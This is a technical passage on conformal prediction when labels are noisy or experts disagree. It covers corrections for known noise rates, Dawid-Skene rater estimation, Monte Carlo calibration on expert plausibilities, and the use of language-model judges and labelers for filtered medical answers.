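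Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans are abnormal and that annotators label half of those as normal, so 950 scans are labeled normal. A system that calls every scan normal has 95% coverage when measured against the labels and 90% when measured against the truth, and it misses every abnormal scan.

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) gives a general formula for how far, and in which direction, true coverage departs from the target when each category has its own threshold. For "abnormal", the formula takes the share of truly abnormal scans that meet the threshold and subtracts the share of scans labelled abnormal that meet it. The average of this difference, apart from a small sampling term, equals the departure from the target for any kind of label noise.

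In the example, the 50 scans labelled abnormal are probably the obvious ones. A threshold with 90% coverage on those scans includes "abnormal" for 45 of them. If it includes "abnormal" for only 25 of the 50 subtle scans that annotators missed, true coverage of abnormal scans is 70%. If the annotators had missed scans at random, the labelled ones would be a fair sample of all 100 abnormal scans, and coverage would stay at 90%.

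Sesia and colleagues show that standard calibration is safe if two conditions hold. The chance of a labeling mistake must depend only on the true label, and the model must tend to score a label higher when it is correct than when it isn't. They concede that it is unclear how to check the second condition in practice.

The effect of labeling errors is easier to see for a filter that deletes claims from text, because each answer's cut-off depends only on the claims that annotators reject. If annotators wrongly reject true claims, the cut-offs can only rise, so the guarantee still holds for the truth. The guarantee may fail if they wrongly accept false claims, because that can only lower the cut-offs.

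### Correcting for a known noise rate

Someone who knows the noise rate can avoid the oversized sets. For each of many thresholds, Penso and colleagues measure N and R on the calibration set and calculate C from the equation above. They then keep the threshold at which C reaches the target. On ImageNet with 20% noise, this reduced the average set from 503 categories to 21.

That figure includes a safety margin for sampling error, which was about two percentage points with 25,000 calibration images. Expert panels rarely label nearly that many. With 20% noise and 95% confidence, the margin stays above ten points until there are nearly 500 examples. With fewer examples, guaranteeing 90% would require a target above 100%, so the method lists every option. The correction did reach about 90% in tests without the margin, but that level is not guaranteed.

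Raters confuse some labels more often than others. A pathologist, for example, is more likely to mistake atypia for harmless tissue than for invasive cancer. Both Penso and colleagues and Sesia and colleagues therefore extend their corrections to a noise matrix, a table of how often each true label goes with each recorded one. They invert the matrix to work back from the scores of the recorded labels to those of the true labels. Sesia and colleagues also handle a matrix known only within a range, but this requires a larger margin. Their margin grows with the number of categories, and when Penso and colleagues tested Sesia and colleagues' method with 100 or more categories and 20% noise, it listed every option.

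Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, tried a related correction on medical images. The correction replaces each calibration score with a weighted average of the recorded label's score and the mean score of all possible labels. They tested it on photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, applying 20% random noise to the labels and aiming for 90% coverage.

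| Calibration | Average diagnoses listed | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 3.95 | 90.2% |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 5.10 | 95.4% |
| Noisy labels, corrected | 4.37 | 92.4% |

A version that estimated the noise rate during training, instead of being given it, also did much better than no correction. But the researchers generated the noise themselves, so it matched the correction's assumptions exactly.

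### Why hard cases break the correction

These corrections assume that, for a given true label, raters are equally likely to err on every item. In practice, raters err more on items that are also difficult for models, as the dermatologists seemed to in the study by Cino and colleagues.

Suppose raters answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They get the 800 easy ones right and effectively guess at random on the 200 hard ones, so 10% of their labels are wrong. A system gives one answer to each question and is also right on all the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so its true coverage is 90%. It also matches 90% of the recorded labels, because its answers to the hard questions are unrelated to the raters' guesses and agree with them half the time.

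The correction gets this badly wrong. Labels that are wrong 10% of the time correspond to an ε of 20%, because half of all random replacements are right. With N at 0.9 and R at 0.5, the equation gives a C of (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 100%. Because this estimate is ten points above the target, the method would loosen the threshold and push true coverage below 90%. Ignoring the noise would have worked better, even though the noise rate was exactly right. Penso and colleagues note that noise can depend on the input, but their method doesn't cover that case.

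A cruder correction needs no assumption about where the errors fall. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, calibrating for 95% coverage of the labels guarantees 90% coverage of the truth. Einbinder and colleagues derive this from an earlier general theorem, although their formula adds the noise to α when it should subtract it. They doubt the correction is very useful, and expert disagreement shows why. If two doctors disagree on 20% of labels and each question has one true answer, at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage of the truth would then require calibrating for 100% coverage of the labels.

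### Estimating each rater's reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the noise rates from the raters' answers without knowing the true labels. Their method is still the standard starting point.

The idea is that reliable raters agree with one another more than unreliable ones do. Suppose that doctor A is right 90% of the time and doctors B and C are each right 60% of the time, on true and false claims alike, and that their mistakes are independent. A will then agree with B on 58% of claims and with C on 58%, while B and C will agree on 52%. In general, if two doctors are right with probabilities a and b, their rate of agreement, G, satisfies

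2G − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three pairs of doctors give three equations in three unknowns. If the doctors do better than chance, the only solution is 90%, 60% and 60%.

Dawid and Skene's method handles any number of raters and labels, and lets each rater have a separate error rate for each true label.

1. Take the share of raters who chose each label as a first estimate of the probability that the label is correct.
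2. Treat those probabilities as the truth, and estimate how common each label is and how often each rater confuses it with the others.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. If A accepts a claim that B and C reject, and true and false claims are equally common, the odds that the claim is true are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1. The estimated confusion rates can also supply the noise matrix for a corrected calibration.

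These estimates can be badly wrong if the mistakes aren't independent. Suppose that B and C learned from the same outdated textbook and always give the same answer, which is still right only 60% of the time. Each agrees with A on 58% of claims, as before, but they now agree with each other on 100%. Solving the equations then gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C and 58% for A, even though A is the best of the three. Hard claims cause a milder version of this problem because everyone's mistakes cluster on them.

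### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers can test how sensitive a method is to label noise by corrupting good labels and calibrating again. *IntroConformal*, which limits the average share of false claims in image descriptions, does this by flipping the labels of 5%, 10% or 15% of calibration claims at random, then measuring errors against the original labels.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reports a similar test on language models that judge which of two answers is better. The method accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough, and aims for at most 10% of accepted verdicts to contradict the human preference. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on the MT-Bench benchmark.

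| Labels flipped | False claims (*IntroConformal*) | Answers left empty (*IntroConformal*) | Wrong verdicts (SCOPE) | Verdicts accepted (SCOPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25.0% | 9.9% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | – | – | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Errors fell as the labels got worse, but the method also accepted fewer verdicts. Flipped labels make a good system's measured error rate higher than its true one. If a share e of accepted verdicts is really wrong and a share f of labels is flipped, the measured rate is e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f. With 5% flips, keeping the measured rate at 10% requires a true error rate of about 5.6%. Badshah and colleagues observed true error rates between 4.6% and 5.6% across four judges and three benchmarks. With 10% flips, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong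 10% of the time, so the method accepts almost nothing.

The filter for image descriptions can also meet its target by emptying answers, because an empty answer counts as having no false claims. With 15% of labels flipped, about 15% of the claims it keeps will look false even if all are true. To bring the average down to 10%, it must empty at least a third of the answers. Its calibration also leaves a margin of about five points for sampling error, which raises the share it must empty to roughly 70%, not far below the 77.1% observed.

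The original conformal factuality method is more fragile still, because one rejected claim makes the whole answer a failure. If an answer contains ten true claims and annotators mislabel 5% of claims at random, the chance that all ten are labeled correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of fully correct answers would have at least one claim marked false. Even if the model never made a mistake, a filter that kept the same number of claims from every answer could keep only two if 90% of answers had to contain no rejected claims. So it would be well worth the time to have annotators recheck the claims they rejected.

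### Errors that raters share

Testing with randomly flipped labels doesn't show the effect of mistakes that all raters make. Suppose raters all miss the false claim in 30% of the answers that contain one. If they find fault with 10% of filtered answers, the true failure rate is 0.10 / 0.7, or 14.3%. A hospital that knew this could calibrate for a measured failure rate of 7% to get a true rate of 10%, but the labels don't reveal how many errors everyone missed. Adding raters who miss the same errors won't help, and their close agreement will make the labels look more accurate than they are.

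The errors that survive a filter may also be unusually hard to spot. A filter keeps the claims to which a model assigns high confidence, and these may include popular misconceptions that the raters also believe. If the raters miss 60% of the faulty answers that remain, a measured failure rate of 10% means a true rate of 25%.

*IntroConformal* acknowledges that its test covers only symmetric noise and that systematic bias could lead to a permissive threshold. Badshah and colleagues also flipped labels uniformly at random, so their finding that noise never broke the 10% limit is limited in the same way. Neither study ran the more demanding test of relabeling 30% of the false claims as true and leaving the true claims alone.

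### Labels written by language models

When a language model labels the claims, any systematic error it makes affects the whole calibration set. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to label their claims and compared its labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from short biographies. The model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of claims and the other's on 77.0%. The two students' labels matched on 73.0%, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the model does as well as a single human annotator.

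Dawid and Skene's reasoning gives a rough estimate of the labellers' accuracy. If all three erred independently, and equally often on true and false claims, these agreement rates would imply that the model mislabelled about 11% of claims and each student about 16%. In the noise tests, flipping 10% of labels was enough to leave most answers empty.

However, the model's errors probably aren't symmetric, because Chen and colleagues instructed it to mark ambiguous claims as false. These strict labels protect the guarantee but make the filter remove more true claims. The specialists who checked news claims for Wilde and colleagues were instructed to mark ambiguous claims as true. Two filters with the same 90% guarantee could therefore treat the same ambiguous claim differently.

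In some of their experiments, gpt-5-nano also wrote the answers that it later labelled. It had a reference text to check them against, which should help. But Philipp and colleagues found that most of the models they tested rated their own medical answers more favorably than other models did. If a model repeats its own mistake when it labels a claim, that mistake will pass through the filter.

For two of its three tasks, *IntroConformal* used labels from GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, which matched one human annotator on 86.0% of 372 claims. This overall rate doesn't show whether the labels are safe to use. If the mismatches are true claims the model rejected, the filter is too strict, but if they are false claims it accepted, the guarantee overstates how factual the output is. Validation studies would be more useful if they reported these two kinds of error separately.

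### Guarantees that a model judge agrees with people

Conformal methods can also limit how often a model judge disagrees with people. SCOPE shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two results, because models tend to favor an answer for its position. The closer the average is to an even split, the less certain the judge is. A calibration set labeled with human preferences then determines how much uncertainty to allow.

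With α at 0.1, the rule adds 0.1 for each accepted verdict that matches the human label and subtracts 0.9 for each one that doesn't, and the total must be at least 1. If the judge is confident enough on 100 calibration pairs, it can therefore contradict the human label on at most nine of them. Without filtering, Llama-3.1-70B contradicted the human preference on 24.5% of MT-Bench pairs. With the rule, it judged only 54% of the pairs and contradicted the human preference on 9.8% of those.

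The proof behind the rule has a gap. It assumes that the chosen threshold will on average do as well on a new pair as on the calibration pairs and the new pair combined, but the method chose the threshold using only the calibration pairs. The average error rate still stayed at or just below 10% when calibration and test pairs came from the same benchmark. It rose to between 15% and 20% when Badshah and colleagues calibrated on an easier benchmark and tested on harder ones. They also left out ties, so the results don't cover pairs on which people had no preference.

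*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a judge decide from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the question to a person. The guarantee aims to limit the error rate with 95% confidence rather than on average, which requires more evidence. For a 10% limit, at most four of 100 accepted verdicts on calibration questions can be wrong. The proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs of thresholds. This search requires a tighter limit, which the researchers report separately.

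The value of such a guarantee depends on the labels it treats as the truth. Badshah and colleagues labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, using exact match, overlap in wording, or another language model's judgment. If a model judges the answers, the guarantee limits how often one model disagrees with another. It is little evidence of whether people would agree until someone checks the second model's judgments against theirs.

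A hospital that uses a model judge to label its calibration set has to allow for two kinds of failure. Suppose that at most 10% of filtered answers contain a claim the judge would reject, and that in at most 8%, the judge would accept every claim but a doctor would reject at least one. Whenever a doctor rejects an answer, one of these failures has occurred, so doctors will reject at most 10% + 8% = 18% of answers. This holds even if the two failures are related. To promise that doctors will accept at least 90% of answers, the hospital must keep the total to at most 10%, for example by allowing 4% for the filter and 6% for the judge.

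The 8% has to refer to whole answers after filtering. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the claims that remain, and each answer has five, up to 10% of answers may contain a wrongly accepted claim. People also have to label the calibration questions on which the judge abstains. If the hospital drops those questions instead, its calibration set will be easier than the questions its doctors ask, and the 10% limit may no longer hold.

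## Calibrating against the spread of expert judgment

Competent experts would disagree on some questions however carefully they checked, and those questions may not have the single true answer that corrections for label noise aim to recover. A guarantee can instead cover the range of answers that experts give. This needs only a small change to the calibration, which is to use a randomly chosen expert's label for each question instead of the majority's label.

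Suppose five doctors answer a large set of multiple-choice questions. They are unanimous on 60% of them and split three to two on the other 40%. A system that always gives the majority answer has a voted coverage of 100%. Its aggregated coverage is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%, because a randomly chosen doctor gives the majority answer to a split question only three times in five. A hospital that calibrates on votes for 90% coverage would find that this system meets its target, even though the aggregated coverage is below 90%.

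Einbinder and colleagues calibrated this way when they used one annotator's label for each photograph. Their sets contained the majority label more often than the 90% target, which they attributed to label noise. But if the annotators' differences are legitimate, the sets worked as intended, because they contained a random annotator's label 90% of the time.

### Turning opinions into plausibilities

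Stutz, Roy and colleagues developed this approach and named the two kinds of coverage in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). Their method first converts the experts' opinions on each calibration case into plausibilities, which are numbers that add up to 1 and express how plausible each answer is. If each expert names a single answer, an answer's plausibility is the share of experts who chose it.

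Dermatologists often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead. Each doctor's first choice gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Tied conditions share the weight for their place, and conditions that the doctor leaves out get nothing. Dividing by the total weight gives the plausibilities. Here is an invented example with three doctors.

| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Total |
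|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: eczema, then psoriasis | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Doctor B: psoriasis, then eczema and ringworm tied | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Doctor C: eczema only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of weights | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Plausibility | 56% | 38% | 6% | 100% |

The rule is simple but somewhat arbitrary. A second choice gets half the weight of the first, whether the doctor thinks it almost as likely as the first or very unlikely. Doctor C, who was sure, also has less influence than either of the two who hedged. Giving each doctor the same total weight would raise eczema from 56% to 61%. Stutz and colleagues don't claim that their rule is the best, and their method works with any other rule.

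### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

The rest of the method, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, adapts split conformal prediction to these plausibilities.

1. For each of the n calibration cases, draw m labels at random, using the plausibilities as probabilities.
2. Score each label by the probability that the model gives it. A high score now means a good fit, unlike the "1 minus the probability" score.
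3. Pool all m × n scores, sort them from smallest to largest, and take as the threshold the one in position ⌊αm(n + 1)⌋ − m + 1, where the brackets mean "round down".
4. For a new case, list every answer to which the model gives at least the threshold probability.

With 99 cases, five labels per case and α = 0.1, the position is 50 − 5 + 1 = 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest of 495 scores. The new case would have added five scores of its own, which the formula treats as the five lowest. With one label per case, the threshold is the tenth smallest of 99 probabilities. This gives the same shortlist as the 90th smallest score did when the score was 1 minus the probability.

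Drawing one label per case is enough for a valid guarantee, but the threshold then depends on which labels are drawn. Stutz and colleagues found that drawing more labels per case made coverage less variable, especially with small calibration sets.

### The dermatology study

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on 1,949 cases of skin disease, each with up to six photographs and ranked diagnoses from several dermatologists. There were 419 possible conditions. In 72.6% of cases, the classifier's three most probable conditions included the one with the highest plausibility, so the researchers set the coverage target at 73%.

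They first calibrated on "voted" labels, taking the condition with the highest plausibility as correct. Voted coverage met the target, but aggregated coverage was only 62%. Monte Carlo calibration with ten labels per case raised aggregated coverage to 73%, on average over 100 random splits. The average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Some of the shorter lists had omitted serious conditions that the dermatologists considered possible, including melanoma.

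The gap of 11 percentage points comes from each doctor's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between doctors, because even a single doctor who lists two conditions in order gives the second a plausibility of 33%.

Voted coverage rose by about as much as aggregated coverage, to roughly 84%. Both methods list every condition above a probability threshold, so calibrating on votes with a target of 84% would have produced much the same lists. But the researchers could not have known from the votes alone to aim for 84%.

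Aggregated coverage is also an average over cases and opinions, so it doesn't ensure that every minority view is included. If nine doctors in ten see a harmless mole in every photograph and the tenth always suspects melanoma, a system that lists only "mole" has 90% aggregated coverage.

### What repeated labels do to the guarantee

With one label per case, the usual proof applies and aggregated coverage is at least 1 − α. With several labels per case, the scores are no longer exchangeable, because scores from the same case tend to be similar, while the new score is the only one from its case. If the doctors were unanimous on every case, the 495 scores would be 99 scores, each repeated five times.

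Stutz and colleagues could prove coverage of only 1 − 2α with two or more labels per case, which is 80% when α is 0.1. Their proof treats the five labels as five separate calibrations, each using a different label from every case. Each calibration gives a candidate answer a p-value, which is the rank of its score among the calibration scores divided by n + 1. The p-value of the correct label is 0.1 or less at most 10% of the time. Using the pooled threshold is equivalent to averaging the five p-values and listing the answers whose average is above 0.1.

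The average of two p-values can be small more often than either p-value is. Suppose a first p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When it is below 0.2, a second p-value equals 0.2 minus the first, and otherwise the two are equal. Each p-value is valid and is 0.1 or less 10% of the time, but their average is 0.1 or less 20% of the time. A proof that holds for any dependence between p-values has to cover this case, which is why α doubles.

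A second version of Stutz and colleagues' method avoids the doubling by setting aside some of the calibration cases to measure how often the averages fall below each level. This raises the guarantee to (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the measurement is off by more than a safety margin. With k cases set aside, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2k). If α is 10% and δ is 1%, the hospital must set aside at least 265 cases, because with fewer the margin exceeds α and the method lists every answer. In the experiments, the second version's sets were about as large as the first's, but their coverage varied slightly more.

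The extra split is unnecessary. In tests, the first version already covered about 1 − α, and a theorem in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) explains why. For data that come in groups, such as pupils in classrooms or repeated measurements of one person, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for a new member of a new group. The labels for one case also form a group. If every case has the same number of labels, Lee, Barber and Willett's threshold is the same as that of Stutz and colleagues.

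The proof is short for 99 cases with five labels each. It is easier to follow if each label's score is 1 minus its probability, which makes the threshold the 450th smallest of 495 scores. If the new case also has five labels, there are 500 scores in total. The cases are exchangeable, and so are the labels within each case, so the label that the hospital wants to cover is equally likely to have any of the 500 scores. Its score is therefore no higher than the 450th smallest of the 500 at least 90% of the time. The hospital doesn't know the new case's five scores, but leaving them out can't lower the 450th smallest score, so coverage is still at least 90%. It is also at most 92% if no two cases share a score.

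When some cases have more labels than others, Lee and colleagues give every case the same total weight, but their theorem doesn't allow the number of labels to depend on what the experts said. Many projects break this rule by asking for a third opinion only when the first two disagree. If 80% of doctors would accept a claim, the share of recorded labels that accept it will average 83%, because the third doctor will usually accept it. Using only the first label for each case would avoid this bias.

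Extra labels make a single calibration more dependable. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 50 calibration groups of five observations and an 80% coverage target, the standard deviation of coverage across trials was about three percentage points with all five observations from each group and nearly six with only one.

But more labels per case can't make up for too few cases. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that the threshold is stricter than necessary when there are few groups (here, cases). With 20 cases and a 90% target, the threshold has to cover 94.5% of the calibration scores, however many doctors label each case.

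### Averaging e-values instead

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) uses e-values to avoid the loss from averaging p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative random variable with an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it reaches 1/α or more is at most α, so it reaches 10 or more at most 10% of the time.

Their e-value divides the new label's score by the average of all the scores:

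E = Sₙ₊₁ / [(S₁ + … + Sₙ + Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1)].

Higher scores again mean a worse fit. The scores are exchangeable, so each has the same expected ratio to the average. The n + 1 ratios always add up to n + 1, so each has an expected value of 1.

With m labels per case, there are m such e-values, one for each set of labels. Their average is also an e-value, even if they are dependent, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Listing every answer whose average e-value is below 1/α therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

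The drawback is that Markov's inequality is often very conservative. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores with an average of 0.5, where each score is minus the natural logarithm of the model's probability. With α = 0.1, the method drops an answer only if its score is at least 5.5, meaning the model gives it a probability of about 0.4% or less.

Gauthier and colleagues compared the two approaches on 857 photographs that people had found ambiguous, with a target coverage of 70%. The p-value method covered about 70% of labels. The e-value method covered about 90% but needed larger sets. They leave open why the p-value method does so much better than its proved bound, but the theorem of Lee and colleagues explains why when every case has the same number of labels. A hospital whose cases meet that condition has little reason to use e-values for aggregated coverage.

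E-values remain useful when α isn't fixed in advance. For example, a doctor may have time to consider only three diagnoses. With e-values, the system can fix the list at three and let the error level vary from patient to patient. This guarantees that the ratio of the actual miss rate to the stated error level is at most 1 on average.

### Applying the method to filtered text

Monte Carlo calibration also works for filters that delete claims. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) describes using it in generation tasks to narrow the candidate answers whenever several labels are available. For conformal factuality, each doctor's labels produce a separate cut-off for a calibration answer.

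Suppose the three claims in the shingles answer have confidence scores of 5, 4 and 3, and the disputed claim is the one that scores 3. Three of the doctors accept every claim, so the filter need not delete anything by their labels. The other two reject the disputed claim, so the cut-off by their labels is just above 3. If five doctors label each of 99 answers, there are 495 cut-offs, one for each doctor on each answer, and the filter uses the 450th smallest. At least 90% of filtered answers will then contain no claim that a randomly chosen doctor would reject.

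For each answer, the hospital should pick one doctor at random and use all of that doctor's labels, rather than draw a label for each claim separately. Suppose an answer has two disputed claims, each of which three doctors accept and two reject. If the same two doctors reject both claims, 60% of the panel accepts the whole answer. If different doctors reject each claim, only 20% accepts it. Separate draws would produce two accepting labels 36% of the time in either case, which makes the filter too strict in the first case and too lenient in the second.

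### Confidence scores and the value of one label

Many AI systems report a confidence score rather than a list of answers, and calibrating these scores on votes creates a similar gap. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single number. It measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often its answer matched a label drawn at random from the annotators' distribution.

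| Data set and model | Calibrated on votes | Calibrated on one random label per case |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs (ResNet-50) | 4.29 points | 1.45 points |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs (RoBERTa-Large) | 10.55 points | 2.82 points |
| ISIC 2019 skin images (EfficientNet-B4) | 18.72 points | 10.09 points |
| DermaMNIST skin images (ResNet-18) | 22.25 points | 5.07 points |

The gap arises because a vote doesn't record how many annotators disagreed. If 70% of annotators choose one answer for each of a group of similar cases, that answer wins every vote, and calibration pushes the model's confidence towards 100% instead of 70%. In a simulation, temperature scaling reduced the gap measured against votes from 3.25 to 1.11 points but increased the gap measured against random labels from 6.26 to 9.64 points. More flexible methods did no better when votes were the target.

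The skin-image results are weaker evidence than the others because Tao and colleagues generated the annotators' labels themselves. They assumed that doctors' confusion depends only on the diagnosis, so an obvious melanoma was as likely to cause disagreement as a subtle one. Each photograph had real labels from about 50 people, and each sentence pair had real labels from about 100.

A single random label per case worked about as well as the full distribution in all eight of their comparisons. Aggregated coverage doesn't require a panel for every case either. In the time five doctors need to label the same 99 answers, they could label 495 different answers once each. With one label per answer, the coverage a hospital actually gets varies around 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points for 99 answers and 1.3 points for 495. Five labels on each of 99 answers can reduce the variation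 from the choice of doctor, but not from the choice of answers.

The doctor who labels each case must be a random choice from the group the guarantee refers to. If each doctor labels only the cases in their own specialty, the guarantee covers specialists' opinions. It's also worth having several doctors label some of the cases, because one label per case doesn't show how much the doctors disagree.

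Recorded labels may also hide doubts that experts had. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) applied the method to galaxies that astronomers sort by shape. They conclude that the difficulty of obtaining suitable label distributions severely limits the method's use for such specialised tasks. For example, if annotators all choose the same category whenever they are unsure, a galaxy that puzzles everyone will look like a clear case. Asking annotators to rank the categories or state their confidence would reveal some of that doubt.

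### Does this cover only opinion?

One objection is that patients want to know what disease they have, not what a randomly chosen dermatologist would call it. Stutz and colleagues reply that identifying the actual condition would often require invasive or expensive tests, so nobody can calibrate on it. Someone who calibrates on majority votes also relies on expert opinion, and also assumes, usually without saying so, that the majority is right. Stutz and colleagues say they make no more assumptions than this and state theirs openly.

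The reply is a fair defence against people who use votes, but it doesn't show that the spread of opinion matches the probability of each disease. Stutz and colleagues sometimes describe the plausibilities as an approximation to that probability. The approximation would be accurate if experts chose each diagnosis as often as it is correct, but they have no reason to do so. Suppose that 30% of lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas and the rest are moles. If every dermatologist knows this and names the more likely diagnosis, all of them will say "mole", and the plausibility of melanoma will be zero. If they all rank melanoma second, its plausibility will be 33%, which is about right in this case but would be the same if only 5% of such lesions were melanomas.

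When a question has a true answer, the experts' majority vote may be much more likely to be right than a random expert's label. If five radiologists are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Calibrating on individual labels then makes the system cover the radiologists' mistakes too, which enlarges the sets. If the radiologists all miss the same nodule, calibrating on either the vote or the individual labels won't correct the error.

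A hospital that can get better evidence should therefore calibrate against it, even if only for some cases. Such evidence may still involve judgement. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which observers examining tissue samples, the usual gold standard, agreed with a kappa of only about 0.5. But a CT scan or a patient's later history can settle many disputes about an X-ray. The objection has much less force where no test could replace the experts' judgement, as with a legal standard such as "appropriate" accuracy or a choice between treatments with different side effects.

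### Weighting experts by past accuracy

Drawing an expert at random gives everyone on the panel the same influence. The main alternative gives more weight to experts who have been right before. The best-known version is mathematician Roger Cooke's method, which risk analysts use to combine expert estimates of uncertain quantities.

Cooke's method begins with test questions to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them, respectively. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for how well the results fit this pattern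 and one for how narrow the ranges are. Experts whose results fit the pattern too poorly get no weight.

For yes-or-no labels, a simpler version could weight doctors by their accuracy on test claims. Suppose the two doctors who reject the shingles claim have much better records and get a weight of 0.3 each, while the other three share the remaining 0.4. The plausibility that the claim is true falls from 60% to 40%, so the weighted majority now rejects it. Monte Carlo calibration works as before, except that it draws doctors according to their weights. The guarantee then covers the opinion of a doctor chosen in proportion to past accuracy. The weights should come from separate questions, because weights fitted to the calibration labels could make those cases differ systematically from new ones.

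Some methods estimate experts' accuracy without known answers. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes STAPLE, an influential method for combining several experts' outlines of a lesion. STAPLE weights each expert by estimates of how often they correctly include diseased areas and exclude healthy ones. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it infers these rates from the outlines themselves, so experts who agree with each other can be rated accurate even when they are wrong. Cooke's test questions avoid this problem because an expert who disagrees with everyone else can still score well.

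Cooke and his collaborators have generally found that weighting experts by performance predicts known quantities better than weighting them equally. Critics such as the decision analyst Robert Clemen have questioned how well this advantage carries over to new questions. Short tests also make the weights unreliable. If two doctors are each right 80% of the time, their scores on a test of 20 yes-or-no claims will differ by about ten percentage points on average through luck alone.

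Test questions need settled answers, because disputed questions can make good experts seem to be guessing, as Elangovan and colleagues showed. But doing well on settled questions may not show who is right about disputed ones. Test questions should also come from the right field. A single weight for all of chemistry would have been misleading for the chemist who did far better within his specialty than outside it.

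Weighting experts by their track records makes most sense when they disagree about facts that someone could eventually check. If two doctors agree on the risks of a treatment but disagree on whether the benefits justify them, a better record of diagnosis doesn't entitle either one to more influence.

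## Covering a chosen share of experts or a set of distributions

Aggregated coverage is an average, so 90% could mean that nine in ten doctors accept every answer, or that all doctors accept the same 90% of answers and none accepts the rest. A hospital might prefer a guarantee about how many doctors will accept each answer, or a prediction of how they will split. Both are possible, but they need more detailed labels than an average does.

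### One answer, several verdicts

Suppose five doctors review an answer that makes three claims. All five accept the first claim, four accept the second and three accept the third. Whether the answer counts as correct depends on how the hospital combines their votes, and sometimes on whether the doctor who rejects the second claim also rejects the third.

| Rule | Three doctors dissent, once each | Two doctors dissent, one of them twice |
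|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each claim | Correct | Correct |
| Unanimous vote on each claim | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Majority of doctors accept the whole answer | Incorrect (2 of 5) | Correct (3 of 5) |
| Chance that a randomly chosen doctor accepts the whole answer | 40% | 60% |

Multiplying the shares of doctors who accept each claim, 1 × 0.8 × 0.6, gives 48%. This is wrong in both cases because it treats a doctor's verdicts on different claims as unrelated.

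Longer answers can produce a starker conflict. If an answer makes five claims and each of five doctors rejects a different one, every claim has the support of four doctors, but no doctor accepts the whole answer. Legal scholars call a similar problem the doctrinal paradox, in which a court can reach opposite results depending on whether its judges vote on each issue or on the outcome.

The number of votes for each claim gives only a range for the share of doctors who accept the whole answer. In the example, the share is 40% if the dissenters are all different people and 60% if they overlap as much as possible. To know the actual figure, a hospital has to keep each doctor's labels for every claim. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of how to detect unsupported claims in AI answers, collected labels this way. Every annotator labelled every claim and recorded any uncertainty and the supporting evidence.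 Agreement (alpha) was only 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator was unsure, and the researchers suggest that future studies record the distribution of labels as well as a single label.

Many filters still rely on one recorded label per claim. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) sorts claims into four classes, counts only "supported" as correct, and requires every claim left after filtering to be supported. It calibrates on 30 answers and, at its strictest target of 95%, uses the highest of their 30 cut-offs. One annotator's label on one claim can therefore determine the cut-off for every future answer.

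### Quorum rules

A hospital can choose a standard between a majority and unanimity by setting a quorum q and counting a claim as correct if at least that share of the panel accepts it. This rule turns any set of votes into a yes or a no, which is all that Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem requires of a label. The ordinary claim-removal algorithm therefore works unchanged, and at least 90% of filtered answers will contain only claims that reach the quorum. No published experiment seems to have tested quorum rules for filtered text, so the calculations here rest on the theorem alone.

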